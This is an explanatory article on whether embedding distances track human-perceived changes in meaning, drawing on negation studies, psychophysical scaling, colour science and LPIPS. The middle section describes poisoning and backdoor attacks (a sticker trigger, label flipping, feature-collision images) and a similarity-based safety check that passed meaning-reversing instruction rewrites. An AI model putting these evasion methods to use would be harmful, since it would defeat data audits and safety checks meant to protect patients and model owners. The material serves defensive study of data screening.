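# Embeddings whose distances track change in perceived meaning, and their use in finding unusual training data

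## What it means for distance to track a change in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a machine-learning model assigns to an input such as a sentence or an image. A given model's lists all have the same length, often several hundred numbers, so each list can serve as the coordinates of a point. These points lie in a space called the model's latent space. "Latent space" also refers to the spaces of a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

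*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) defines a text embedding model as one that places texts of similar meaning close together and texts of dissimilar meaning far apart, and adds that the notion of similarity depends entirely on the training task. If one model is trained to match questions with answers and another to group documents by topic, they may therefore differ in which of two sentences they place closer to a third. Engineers use these distances to search collections and to find duplicates. Looking for inputs that someone has tampered with, or for training examples that will teach a model something harmful, is more demanding because it depends on how far apart two points are as well as which point is nearest.

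### Two ways to measure distance

Suppose a model gives each input only two numbers, and three inputs have the embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (6, 8). The Euclidean distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. The distance from a to b is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, and the distance from a to c is √(9 + 16) = 5.

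Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For a and b the result is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For a and c it is (18 + 32)/(5 × 10) = 1, because c points in the same direction as a, though it is twice as long. So c is nearer to a by cosine similarity, even though b is nearer by Euclidean distance.

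Many systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, after which the two measures always rank pairs in the same order. Euclidean distance then equals √(2(1 − cosine)), which is 0.28 for a and b. But how many times farther apart one pair is than another still depends on the measure. A pair with a cosine of 0.84 has a Euclidean distance of 0.57, twice that of a and b. Engineers often use 1 − cosine as a distance too, and by that measure the pair is four times as far apart as a and b (0.16 versus 0.04).

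### One instruction and four edits

The number of characters changed in a sentence is a poor guide to the change in its meaning. If "The patient must take aspirin before surgery" is mistyped with "asprin", one letter is lost and any nurse will still read the sentence correctly. Inserting "not" after "must" adds four characters, counting the space, and turns the instruction into a prohibition. Replacing words to produce the paraphrase "The patient needs aspirin ahead of the operation" deletes 23 characters and adds 27, but the patient receives the same treatment.

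A fourth sentence, "No aspirin until the operation is over", changes both the wording and the instruction. The edits fill a four-cell table.

| | Small change in meaning | Large change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Small surface change** | The patient must take asprin before surgery. | The patient must not take aspirin before surgery. |
| **Large surface change** | The patient needs aspirin ahead of the operation. | No aspirin until the operation is over. |

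In images also, the number of pixels that change doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Dimming the lights changes almost every pixel of a photograph but not its subject, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 on a prescription.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, describe the columns geometrically. They subtract the embedding of the original sentence from the embedding of the edited one, which gives an arrow from the original to the edit. They call the arrow nuisance motion if the edit preserves meaning and semantic motion if it changes meaning. In an embedding that tracked meaning perfectly, nuisance arrows would have length zero, however much the wording had changed.

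Current text embeddings do not reach that ideal, and the top-right and bottom-left cells are the difficult ones. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a plain negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. In one model, the paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94. This example is harder than most, though. Across all the pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time.

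This has much to do with how people write. They reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measures this with word overlap, the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. For the aspirin sentence, the overlap is 0.88 for the version with "not" and 0.27 for the paraphrase. When Frias compared reversals and restatements as people naturally write them, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons.

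Frias then built pairs for all four cells of the table to compare reversals and faithful rewrites at equal word overlap. Most of the effect vanished, and the reversal now moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal with a probability between 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These models' embeddings do reflect the change in meaning, but in ordinary text the change in wording can outweigh it. The study is small, with ten pairs per cell and one person's labels, so its exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the result.

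Frias audited a deployed safety check that compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, yet scored 0.9608.

Two other tests hold the surface change roughly constant, and embeddings do better on them. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted one word into the same sentences, either "not" or a harmless article, and tested whether "not" moved the embedding further. For one Dutch model on short descriptions of job skills, the similarities for "not" and for the article barely overlapped (0.02, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap). With FastText, an older model, the article moved the embedding further. Michail, Psychias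 and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, checked whether a sentence in another language lay closer to its English original or to an English version with one change in meaning. No model was always right, but negation was the easiest of the four alterations to detect. Harder ones included swapping who did what to whom, as in "the doctor warned the patient" and "the patient warned the doctor", which contain the same words.

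Adding "not" to a sentence also doesn't always change its meaning. "The patient must not go into surgery without aspirin" gives the same order as the original. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical questions and their paraphrases, rewordings that used negation had a mean embedding distance of 0.274, compared with 0.237 for simple word substitutions, even where the clinical meaning was preserved. A model that placed every rewording with "not" far from its original would more often assign large distances to sentences with the same meaning.

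### Proportional agreement and rank agreement

The goal can now be put exactly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between the embeddings of two inputs, and let h(x, y) be the perceived change between them, a number that researchers estimate from people's judgements. The goal is an embedding for which

d(x, y) = k × h(x, y)

for every pair of inputs in the intended range, with a single positive constant k. This is proportional agreement: a distance twice as large corresponds to a change that people judge twice as large. In practice the equation can hold only approximately, since people differ.

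A weaker goal is to put similar things nearer each other than dissimilar things. This requires only rank agreement, meaning that whenever people judge one change smaller than another, its distance is smaller too. Suppose people judge the misspelling, the paraphrase and the reversal of the aspirin sentence to be changes of size 1, 2 and 20. Distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.40 are proportional to those judgments, while distances of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 agree with them only in rank. A search engine returns results in the same order with either set. A filter that flags anything at least five times as far away as a typical harmless edit works with the first set but flags nothing with the second.

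Common benchmarks do not require proportional agreement. Cao compared cosines with human ratings on a standard collection of sentence pairs and found that they rose together but did not match in value. Pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 received cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 from most models, and between 0.6 and 1 from one family of models. The benchmark's usual score, Pearson correlation, measures how closely the points follow a straight line and does not depend on where that line starts or how steeply it rises, so a model can score well while giving unrelated sentences a similarity of 0.7.

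The equation also doesn't specify what people should judge. On that collection's human rating scale, two sentences that share only a topic score 0.2, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information score 0.6. Cao argues that such a scale mostly measures topic. The aspirin instruction and its negation are nearly identical in topic, but a nurse deciding what to do would call them opposites. We can say whether an embedding tracks perceived change only after specifying which kind of change we mean and for what purpose.

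### Harmless changes, attacks and outliers

A benign variation is a change that arises without intent to mislead and preserves the relevant meaning. Examples include the misspelling "asprin", a paraphrase, and a photograph taken in worse light. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* imitated ordinary human typing by introducing misspellings such as "dicsharge" into clinical questions, swapping words for others that sound alike, and deleting words. The definition needs both conditions because an accidental deletion can still change the meaning, as when a tired clerk drops the "not" from a prohibition.

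A manipulated input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model respond wrongly. If the alteration is slight and made when the trained model is in use, the result is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images that made a vision system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

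A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. Some poisoned examples lower the model's overall accuracy, some make it fail on one chosen input, and some plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor that made a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they had a small yellow sticker on them. An adversarial example exploits the model as its owner trained it, while the sticker works because poisoned images trained the model to respond to it. The model behaves normally without the sticker, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

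An outlier is an example that lies far from the others under a stated distance, whatever the reason. If a hospital trains a model on ten thousand routine instructions for surgical patients and one genuine, correct note on treating a snakebite, that note may well be an outlier, but deleting it would make the model worse.

Conversely, an attacker can corrupt a training example without moving its embedding. Suppose each instruction carries a label, "gives the drug" or "withholds the drug", and an attacker changes the label on "The patient must take aspirin before surgery" to "withholds the drug". The sentence is unchanged, so its embedding stays where it was, among hundreds like it. Goldblum and colleagues also describe attacks that rely on closeness. The attacker picks a target image for the model to get wrong, then alters a training image from another class until its embedding lies near the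 target's, while keeping the visible change small. The altered image still looks correctly labelled to a person. It may stand out among images with its own label yet have many close neighbours in the whole collection.

Using embeddings to find harmful training data depends on three assumptions. First, a large distance between two embeddings means a difference that a person would also call large. Second, harmful examples differ from harmless ones in meaning, because a distance that tracks meaning can't detect other differences, such as a difference in labels. Third, that difference in meaning is large compared with ordinary variation. If paraphrases, rare cases and spelling errors spread the harmless examples widely, a poisoned example can lie among them. If all three assumptions hold, sorting a training set by distance would put the harmful examples near the top, and a person could check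 those few instead of reading everything.

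## How perceived change is measured

In the equation d(x, y) = k × h(x, y), a computer can calculate d, but h has to be estimated from people's judgments. Psychologists have been estimating such quantities since the nineteenth century. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) divides their methods into direct and indirect. With a direct method, the person supplies the numbers, for example by giving a rating from 0 to 10. With an indirect method, the person only judges which of two things is greater, and the researcher uses a model of how people judge to calculate the numbers from many such answers.

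### Just-noticeable differences

The oldest unit of perceived change is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people detect reliably. Researchers often take "reliably" to mean correct answers 75% of the time in tasks where guessing would succeed half the time. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that this difference grows roughly in proportion to the starting amount. If someone can just tell 102 grams from 100, Weber's law implies that they would need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200.

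Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that every just-noticeable difference is an equal step of sensation, so the number of steps between two things measures how different they feel. If each step multiplies a weight by 1.02, going from 100 to 200 grams takes ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 steps, and so does going from 200 to 400. Felt weight therefore grows with the logarithm of physical weight.

Fechner's count depends on the assumption that a large difference feels as large as the sum of the small ones that make it up. No detection experiment can check this assumption. Colour scientists later built their distance formulas on it too.

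### From choices to a scale

In a forced choice between two items, the person must pick one and cannot answer "equal". This removes one source of disagreement, because some people are much more willing than others to call two things the same.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model in 1927 that turns the frequencies of such choices into a scale. He supposed that the same item makes a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the item's true strength, ψ. A person who compares A with B compares two momentary impressions, and sometimes the weaker item wins. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all items have the same spread. The probability of choosing A is then

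P(A over B) = Φ((ψA − ψB) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To get the scale, a researcher reads the formula backwards and converts each observed share into its z.

Suppose 100 nurses see pairs of edits to the aspirin instruction and choose the edit in each pair that changed it more. Sixty-nine pick the paraphrase over the misspelling, and 84 pick the reversal over the paraphrase. A share of 0.69 corresponds to z = 0.50, and 0.84 to z = 0.99. With the misspelling at 0, the paraphrase lies at 0.50 and the reversal at 1.49, in units of s. Φ(1.49) is 0.93, so the scale predicts that about 93 nurses will pick the reversal over the misspelling, a comparison that was not used to build the scale. If only 70 do, no single scale of this kind fits the answers.

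Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and P(A over B) = πA / (πA + πB). The gap between two items is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. For the nurses, the gaps are ln(69/31) = 0.80 and ln(84/16) = 1.66, and the model predicts that 92% would pick the reversal over the misspelling. The two models assume different shapes for the noise, and with ordinary amounts of data it is hard to tell which is right. Choice frequencies measure small differences well because people sometimes confuse the items, but both models have trouble when everyone agrees. If all 100 nurses pick the reversal, the formula gives an infinite gap, and the researcher learns only that the gap is large.

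### What a scale allows one to claim

Psychologists classify scales by which statements about their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the gap from 10° to 30° is twice the gap from 10° to 20°, but 20° is not twice as warm as 10°. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one value is twice as large as another.

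The nurses' answers place the three changes on an interval scale. They support the claim that the step from paraphrase to reversal is about twice the step from misspelling to paraphrase. They don't support the claim that the reversal is three times as large a change as the paraphrase, because adding 5 to all three values would fit the answers equally well. Proportional agreement needs ratios of this kind. Adding the untouched sentence as a zero doesn't help much, because almost everyone would judge any edit a larger change than none.

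Researchers can avoid this problem by scaling the items themselves instead of the changes. Differences between values on an interval scale have a true zero, which is why one gap in temperature can be twice another. The difference between any two scaled items therefore has a true zero, as h must.

According to Reisenzein and Junge, most emotion researchers analyse ratings as if they formed an interval scale, while critics insist that they are only ordinal, and few people have tested which is right. The choice affects results. Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments*, asked seven observers to rate each of 2,000 colour pairs from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("very similar"), then trained models to predict the ratings. The best model accounted for 70% of the variation in ratings, compared with 48%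 for a model that used only differences in red, green and blue values. Calculating these percentages means treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Recoding "very similar" as 7 would keep the ratings in the same order but change the percentages.

### Comparing one difference with another

In the nineteenth century, the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau asked painters to mix a grey midway between black and white. This required them to judge when two clearly visible differences were equal in size, not whether they could detect a difference. In 2003, Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang turned this kind of judgement into a method called maximum likelihood difference scaling. In *MLDS*, Knoblauch and Maloney provide software for the method and a test of whether a person's answers are consistent with the resulting scale.

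A person sees three greys in a row and judges whether the middle one differs more from the left or from the right. In a variant, the person compares two separate pairs. Suppose the greys have perceived values of 0, 1 and 3, so the differences are 1 and 2, and the judgement carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person then picks the larger difference with probability Φ(2 − 1) = 0.84. In practice the researcher knows the answers but not the values, so a program searches for the set of values that makes the recorded answers most probable. Ten greys form 45 pairs and 990 pairs of pairs, but a fraction of those comparisons is enough to estimate the values.

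The result is an interval scale of greys and so a ratio scale of the differences between them. It depends on two assumptions. First, as *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* explains, the method treats the noise as normally distributed and equally large everywhere on the scale. Second, the method assumes additivity. Because every item has a single value on a line, the difference between the first and third of three ordered items must equal the sum of the differences from first to second and from second to third. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, object that an analysis with additivity built in can't show whether additivity holds.

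Difference scaling can measure more than simple sensations. Reisenzein and Junge used it to measure the intensity of emotions, and found that the values were much more precise than ratings and apparently met the conditions for an interval scale. This gives some reason to think the method could work for changes in meaning, at least where the items vary along one dimension, though it takes more of each person's time than rating does.

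| Method | What the person judges | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranking | Which change is larger | The order of the changes |
| Rating | How similar two items are, from 1 to 4 | The order, and equal steps only by assumption |
| Forced choice with Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's model | Which change is larger, over many trials | An interval scale of changes, if the noise model holds |
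| Difference scaling | Which of two differences is larger, over many trials | An interval scale of items and a ratio scale of differences, if noise is constant and differences add up |
| Magnitude estimation | How many times as large one change is as another | A ratio scale, if people use numbers as the researcher assumes |

In magnitude estimation, researchers ask people for the ratios that proportional agreement requires. But Reisenzein and Junge consider it highly questionable that the method yields a ratio scale, and some people find the task hard to learn.

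### From comparisons to a map

Sentences and photographs differ in many respects at once, so they can't be placed along a single line as greys can. Multidimensional scaling represents each item as a point in a space of two or more dimensions and tries to arrange the points so that their distances match people's judgements of dissimilarity, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between towns. The non-metric version, which Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed in the early 1960s, uses only the rank order of the judgements. If people judge items i and j to be less different than items k and l, the distance between i and j must be no greater than the distance between k and l.

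The order of distances alone can narrow down the distances themselves, given enough points. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and the first two are fixed to set the scale. The comparisons show only that the third point is more than 1 from the second, so it could lie at 2.1 or at 50. A fourth point at 1.9 is less than 1 from the second point and closer to the third point than to the first. With these comparisons added, the third point must lie between 2 and 4. Each further point adds comparisons that narrow the range.

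Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* that this works in general, confirming a conjecture from the 1960s. Anyone who knows the order of all the distances among a large enough set of points can approximately reconstruct the arrangement, up to shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniformly resizing it. These operations preserve the ratios between distances, so under the theorem's conditions, complete rank agreement means the embedding's distances are almost exactly proportional to the original ones.

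The conditions are demanding, however. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) requires the items to be points in a Euclidean (ordinary flat) space with the same number of dimensions as the reconstruction. As more items are added, they must fill a connected region ever more densely, and the comparisons must cover every pair of distances. He then shows that comparisons with a shared item ("is i closer to j or to k?") are enough. He also shows that, when all comparisons are available, the error shrinks at least as fast as the largest hole the points leave in the region. The comparisons must also be free of errors, but human judgements are not. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* covers the case where some comparisons are reversed.

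Filling the region is the hardest condition for a text embedding to meet. Filling it with points spaced a tenth of its width apart takes about ten points on a line, a thousand in a cube, and 10³⁰⁰ in 300 dimensions. No collection of sentences is nearly that large, so in practice an embedding can agree with every comparison people have made and still get the ratios between distances badly wrong.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee, however many points there are, that the reconstructed distances are proportional to the changes people judge. If the judged changes are the square roots of some underlying distances, both have the same order, and the reconstruction returns the underlying distances. An embedding built from it would rank changes exactly as people do but overstate large changes relative to small ones.

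Shepard used such maps to study how readily people and animals extend a response from one stimulus to another. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he plotted twelve sets of results, from people and pigeons, for stimuli such as colours, sizes and speech sounds. In each case generalisation fell off roughly exponentially with distance on the map:

g = e^(−cd),

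where g is the strength of generalisation, d the distance and c a positive constant. With c = 1, g is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3.

Shepard explained the pattern by supposing that an animal which finds one berry edible must guess how far the class of edible berries extends. If the class covers a stretch of length 4 along some dimension, and the animal doesn't know where the stretch starts, a berry at distance 1 from the first is also edible with probability 3/4. For a class of length S and a distance d below S, the probability is 1 − d/S. The animal doesn't know S either, so it must average over the possible lengths. If S follows a gamma distribution with shape 2, which is one natural choice, the average probability decays exactly exponentially with d. For many other distributions the decay is close to exponential.

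Under this law, researchers can convert confusion rates into distances by taking logarithms. If people treat the items in one pair as the same 37% of the time and those in another pair 14% of the time, the second pair is about twice as far apart. The law also implies that a similarity score and a distance can't both be proportional to perceived change. Beyond a distance of three or four units, there is almost no generalisation left to measure, so the method, like forced choice, measures large changes poorly.

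### Tversky's objections

All of this treats dissimilarity as a distance. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgements of similarity break the rules that define a distance. A distance must be the same in both directions, but when he offered 69 people the choice between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and the reverse, 66 preferred the first. In each of 21 pairs of countries, most people preferred to liken the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

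A distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were not similar at all. He conceded that this doesn't strictly refute the inequality. The inequality adds distances, and neither ordinal nor interval data fix their zero, so any set of judgements can be made to satisfy it by adding a large enough constant to every distance between different items.

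His third objection was that the similarity of two things depends on the other options present. When people were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%. People grouped the countries by politics when the set included two communist countries, and by region when it included two Nordic ones.

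Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead of points. The similarity of a to b rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has. Features that only a has count more, because a is the subject of the comparison. Suppose North Korea has 5 known features and China has 10, and they share 4. If each shared feature adds 1, each feature unique to the subject subtracts 0.8, and each feature unique to the other country subtracts 0.2, then North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2 = −1.

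Defenders of spatial models responded by adding terms to the models. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that perceived dissimilarity depends on both the distance between two items and how crowded the space is around each one. If crowding around the subject of the comparison counts for more than crowding around the other item, judgements become asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from biases towards individual items, such as familiarity, rather than from the similarity between them. The usual reply to the other two objections is that people change the weight they give to each dimension from one question to the next. Jamaica is close to Cuba when people think about geography, and Cuba is close to the Soviet Union when they think about politics. But no single set of weights makes both pairs close and leaves Jamaica far from the Soviet Union.

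These replies keep the map by treating distance on it as only one factor in the judgement. An embedding with Euclidean distance measures only that factor, so it can match people's judgements only where the question, the direction of comparison and the set of alternatives stay fixed. Checking an edited instruction against its original can meet that condition, because the original is always the reference and the question is always whether the patient would receive different treatment.

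### Colour as a test case

Colour is free of most of these complications. A person can match the appearance of any light by mixing three primary lights, so three numbers are enough to describe it, and researchers have measured colour differences for over a century. But the distance between two colours' numbers doesn't reliably show how different the colours look. David MacAdam showed this in 1942, using about 25,000 matches by a single observer. Around each of 25 colours on a chart, he drew the region within which the observer's matches scattered. The regions were ellipses that pointed in different directions and were much larger in some parts of the chart than in others. If distances on the chart had tracked perception, the regions would have been circles of equal size.

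The International Commission on Illumination, known by its French initials CIE, tried to even out the ellipses by transforming the coordinates. Its CIELAB space of 1976 gives each colour a lightness L\*, a position a\* between green and red and a position b\* between blue and yellow. The difference between two colours is the Euclidean distance

ΔE = √(ΔL\*² + Δa\*² + Δb\*²).

The ellipses became rounder but did not become equal circles. The commission's later formula, CIEDE2000, splits a colour difference into lightness, colour strength and hue, and weights each part according to where in the space the colours lie. The commission designed CIELAB for small differences, but Brainard points out in *Proximity matters* that researchers also use it widely for large ones, on the unproven assumption that a large difference is the sum of the small differences along a path.

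Riemannian geometry, the geometry of curved spaces, makes that idea exact. *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* (2015) describes the construction. Measurements of just-noticeable differences around a colour yield a small matrix G, and a short step x from that colour has squared length xᵀGx. For example, if a just-noticeable step is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other, the squared length is 4x₁² + x₂², and the steps of length 1 form the ellipse of just-noticeable colours. G can vary from colour to colour, as MacAdam's ellipses do. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its short steps, and the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them.

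A suitably curved surface can represent the perceived proportions of a circle of hues, which a flat surface cannot. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) gives the circumference of this circle as about 4πr, where r is its perceived radius, while a circle on a flat surface has a circumference of 2πr.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

In a Riemannian model, distances along a shortest path add up, however curved the space is. Suppose B lies on a shortest path from A to C, and each half of the path has length 1. The distance from A to C is then 2. If it were 1.6, there would have to be a path of length 1.6, and the path through B would not be the shortest. This holds for every choice of G, so a single confirmed case where the distance along a shortest path is less than the sum of its parts rules out all Riemannian models of perceived difference.

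The American colour scientist Deane Judd had suspected since the 1960s that colour behaves this way, and called the effect diminishing returns. Roxana Bujack and colleagues tested for it using greys, which they assumed lie on a shortest path between black and white, and published the results in PNAS in 2022. *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception* (Stark, Turton and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Online participants saw three greys in a row and chose which outer grey differed more from the middle one. There were 320 triads, each with 200 to 350 answers, and the differences ranged from 0 to 30 units of L\*.

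The analysis compares two models. In the additive one, each grey has a value ψ on a line, and people compare the gaps between values. In the other, the perceived difference is a function of the gap, f(|ψ₁ − ψ₂|). If f is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, large gaps shrink relative to small ones. For example, f(L) = L^0.68 turns a path of length 1 into a difference of 1 and a path of length 2 into a difference of 1.6. The standard repair is to apply such a function to path length in general, which keeps the Riemannian paths but gives up the claim that their length is the perceived difference. The result still obeys the triangle inequality, because f(a + b) is never larger than f(a) + f(b) when f is concave and starts at zero.

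Because f always increases, it never changes which of two differences is larger, so its shape can be inferred only from how often people choose correctly. With the function above and noise of 1, people would correctly choose a difference of 12.5 over one of 10 about 78% of the time, but 30 over 27.5 only about 72% of the time. With an additive scale, the two percentages would be the same. Bujack and colleagues found that adding f to the model substantially improved its predictions of held-out answers, and their estimated f was concave.

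Brainard finds the test compelling but notes that no experiment has established that the greys form a shortest path, although he would find a detour through coloured stimuli surprising. He also notes that the analysis pooled many people, so the group might break additivity even if no individual does. Another weakness is the noise assumption from difference scaling. If people's judgements become noisier as differences grow, accuracy falls even without concavity, and the fitted f would reflect that drop because the model holds the noise constant.

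Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with a calibrated screen and analysed answers from 33 people. A simple linear scale predicted 63.0% of answers, a curved scale of greys 65.1%, and a curved scale together with f 66.4%. The estimated f was again concave. But the improvement from adding f, which bears on additivity, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), so the replication agrees with the online result but doesn't settle the matter on its own.

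In the Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement, Bujack suggested that ordinary geometry might need only a function that shrinks long distances, though "we can't prove it yet". A 2025 follow-up by Stark, Turton and Bujack, *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, makes that simple version unlikely. They ran the triad experiment with 755 people along two lines of constant lightness, from green to pink and from blue to orange. They chose the lines where CIELAB, CIEDE2000 and older data on constant hue agreed best about the shortest path, which partly answers Brainard's first caveat. Accuracy fell as the differences grew on both lines, and both estimated functions were concave. But the functions differed, and the one from one line predicted answers on the other less well. Perceived difference therefore depends on where the colours lie in the space as well as on the length of the path,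 and two lines are too few to show how.

Colour categories may also complicate measurement. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* analyses small and large differences separately, because people may judge them using different representations of colour. If a boundary such as the one between blue and green matters more for large differences, perceived difference cannot be a function of path length alone.

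A useful geometry of colour is still possible even though Riemannian models fail. Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) derive definitions of hue, saturation and lightness from a perceptual distance with diminishing returns in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*. Embeddings can still be used too, since they usually measure distance straight through the space and not along a path of possible inputs. For example, three greys with distances of 1, 1 and 1.6 fit exactly at the corners of a triangle. The greys then have to lie along a curve, which is longer than the straight line between its ends.

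Euclidean distances between embeddings rescaled to length 1 already show diminishing returns, because the embeddings lie on a sphere. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, each step is 0.77 and the distance from first to last is 1.41, less than the steps' sum of 1.53. The same points show the opposite of diminishing returns with 1 − cosine, where each step is 0.29 and the distance from first to last is 1.

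## Learning a distance between images from human comparisons

Pixel-by-pixel differences are a poor measure of how different two photographs look to people. Blurring a picture, for example, changes its pixel values little but its appearance a lot. Researchers therefore compare the features that a neural network computes from each image, and adjust the comparison using people's choices about which images look more alike.

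### LPIPS and small patches

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known distance of this kind, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS starts from a network already trained to classify the objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. For a given image, each layer of the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called features, at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to more complex ones.

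Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI?*, write out the distance between images x and y, which in slightly simpler notation is

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖².

x̂ₗₚ is the vector of features for image x in layer l at position p, rescaled to length 1. The formula subtracts the matching vector for y, multiplies each difference by its learned weight in wₗ (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry), and adds up the squares. It then averages over the nₗ positions in the layer and sums over the layers.

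Suppose a layer has one position and two features, with values (3, 4) for x and (8, 6) for y. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. With both weights at 1, the layer contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With weights of 2 and 0.5, it contributes 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, because the first feature now counts for more. Since the formula squares the differences, an edit that changes every rescaled feature by twice as much produces four times the distance.

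To learn the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), with about 484,000 human choices. For each one, a person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two altered versions of it, and had to pick the version closer to the original. A choice took about three seconds. Most of the altered patches came from 425 distortions, including blur, noise, colour shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-generating networks. The rest were outputs of real programs for tasks such as sharpening video. The team used small patches partly to reduce the influence of the picture's subject on the answers, so the judgements concern appearance much more than meaning.

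People doing this task can choose which aspect of similarity to focus on, so the team also ran a test with correct answers. Participants saw an original patch and a second patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. A good metric should assign the smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse most often.

During training, the metric gives the distances d₀ and d₁ from each original image to its two altered versions. A small second network converts them into a predicted share of people who will prefer one version, as Hepburn, Santos-Rodríguez and Portilla (2024) explain in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice*. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the votes. If someone replaced every distance with its square root, a retrained second network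 could undo the change and predict the same votes. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether LPIPS or its square root better measures how much an image has changed.

Hepburn and colleagues compared six metrics on BAPPS patches held back from training. A metric's score is the average share of people who agreed with its choice. Guessing scores 0.5, and no metric can score above 0.6 on a comparison where people split three to two. LPIPS scored 0.694, the Euclidean distance between pixels scored 0.634, and SSIM, an older formula that compares local patterns of brightness, scored 0.631. PIM, a network metric trained on video without human judgements, scored 0.693, almost the same as LPIPS.

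That last result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks trained without human labels agreed with people about as well as networks trained to name objects, while an untrained network did much worse. Most of the agreement seems to come from learning the structure of images in general, and the human choices only refine it.

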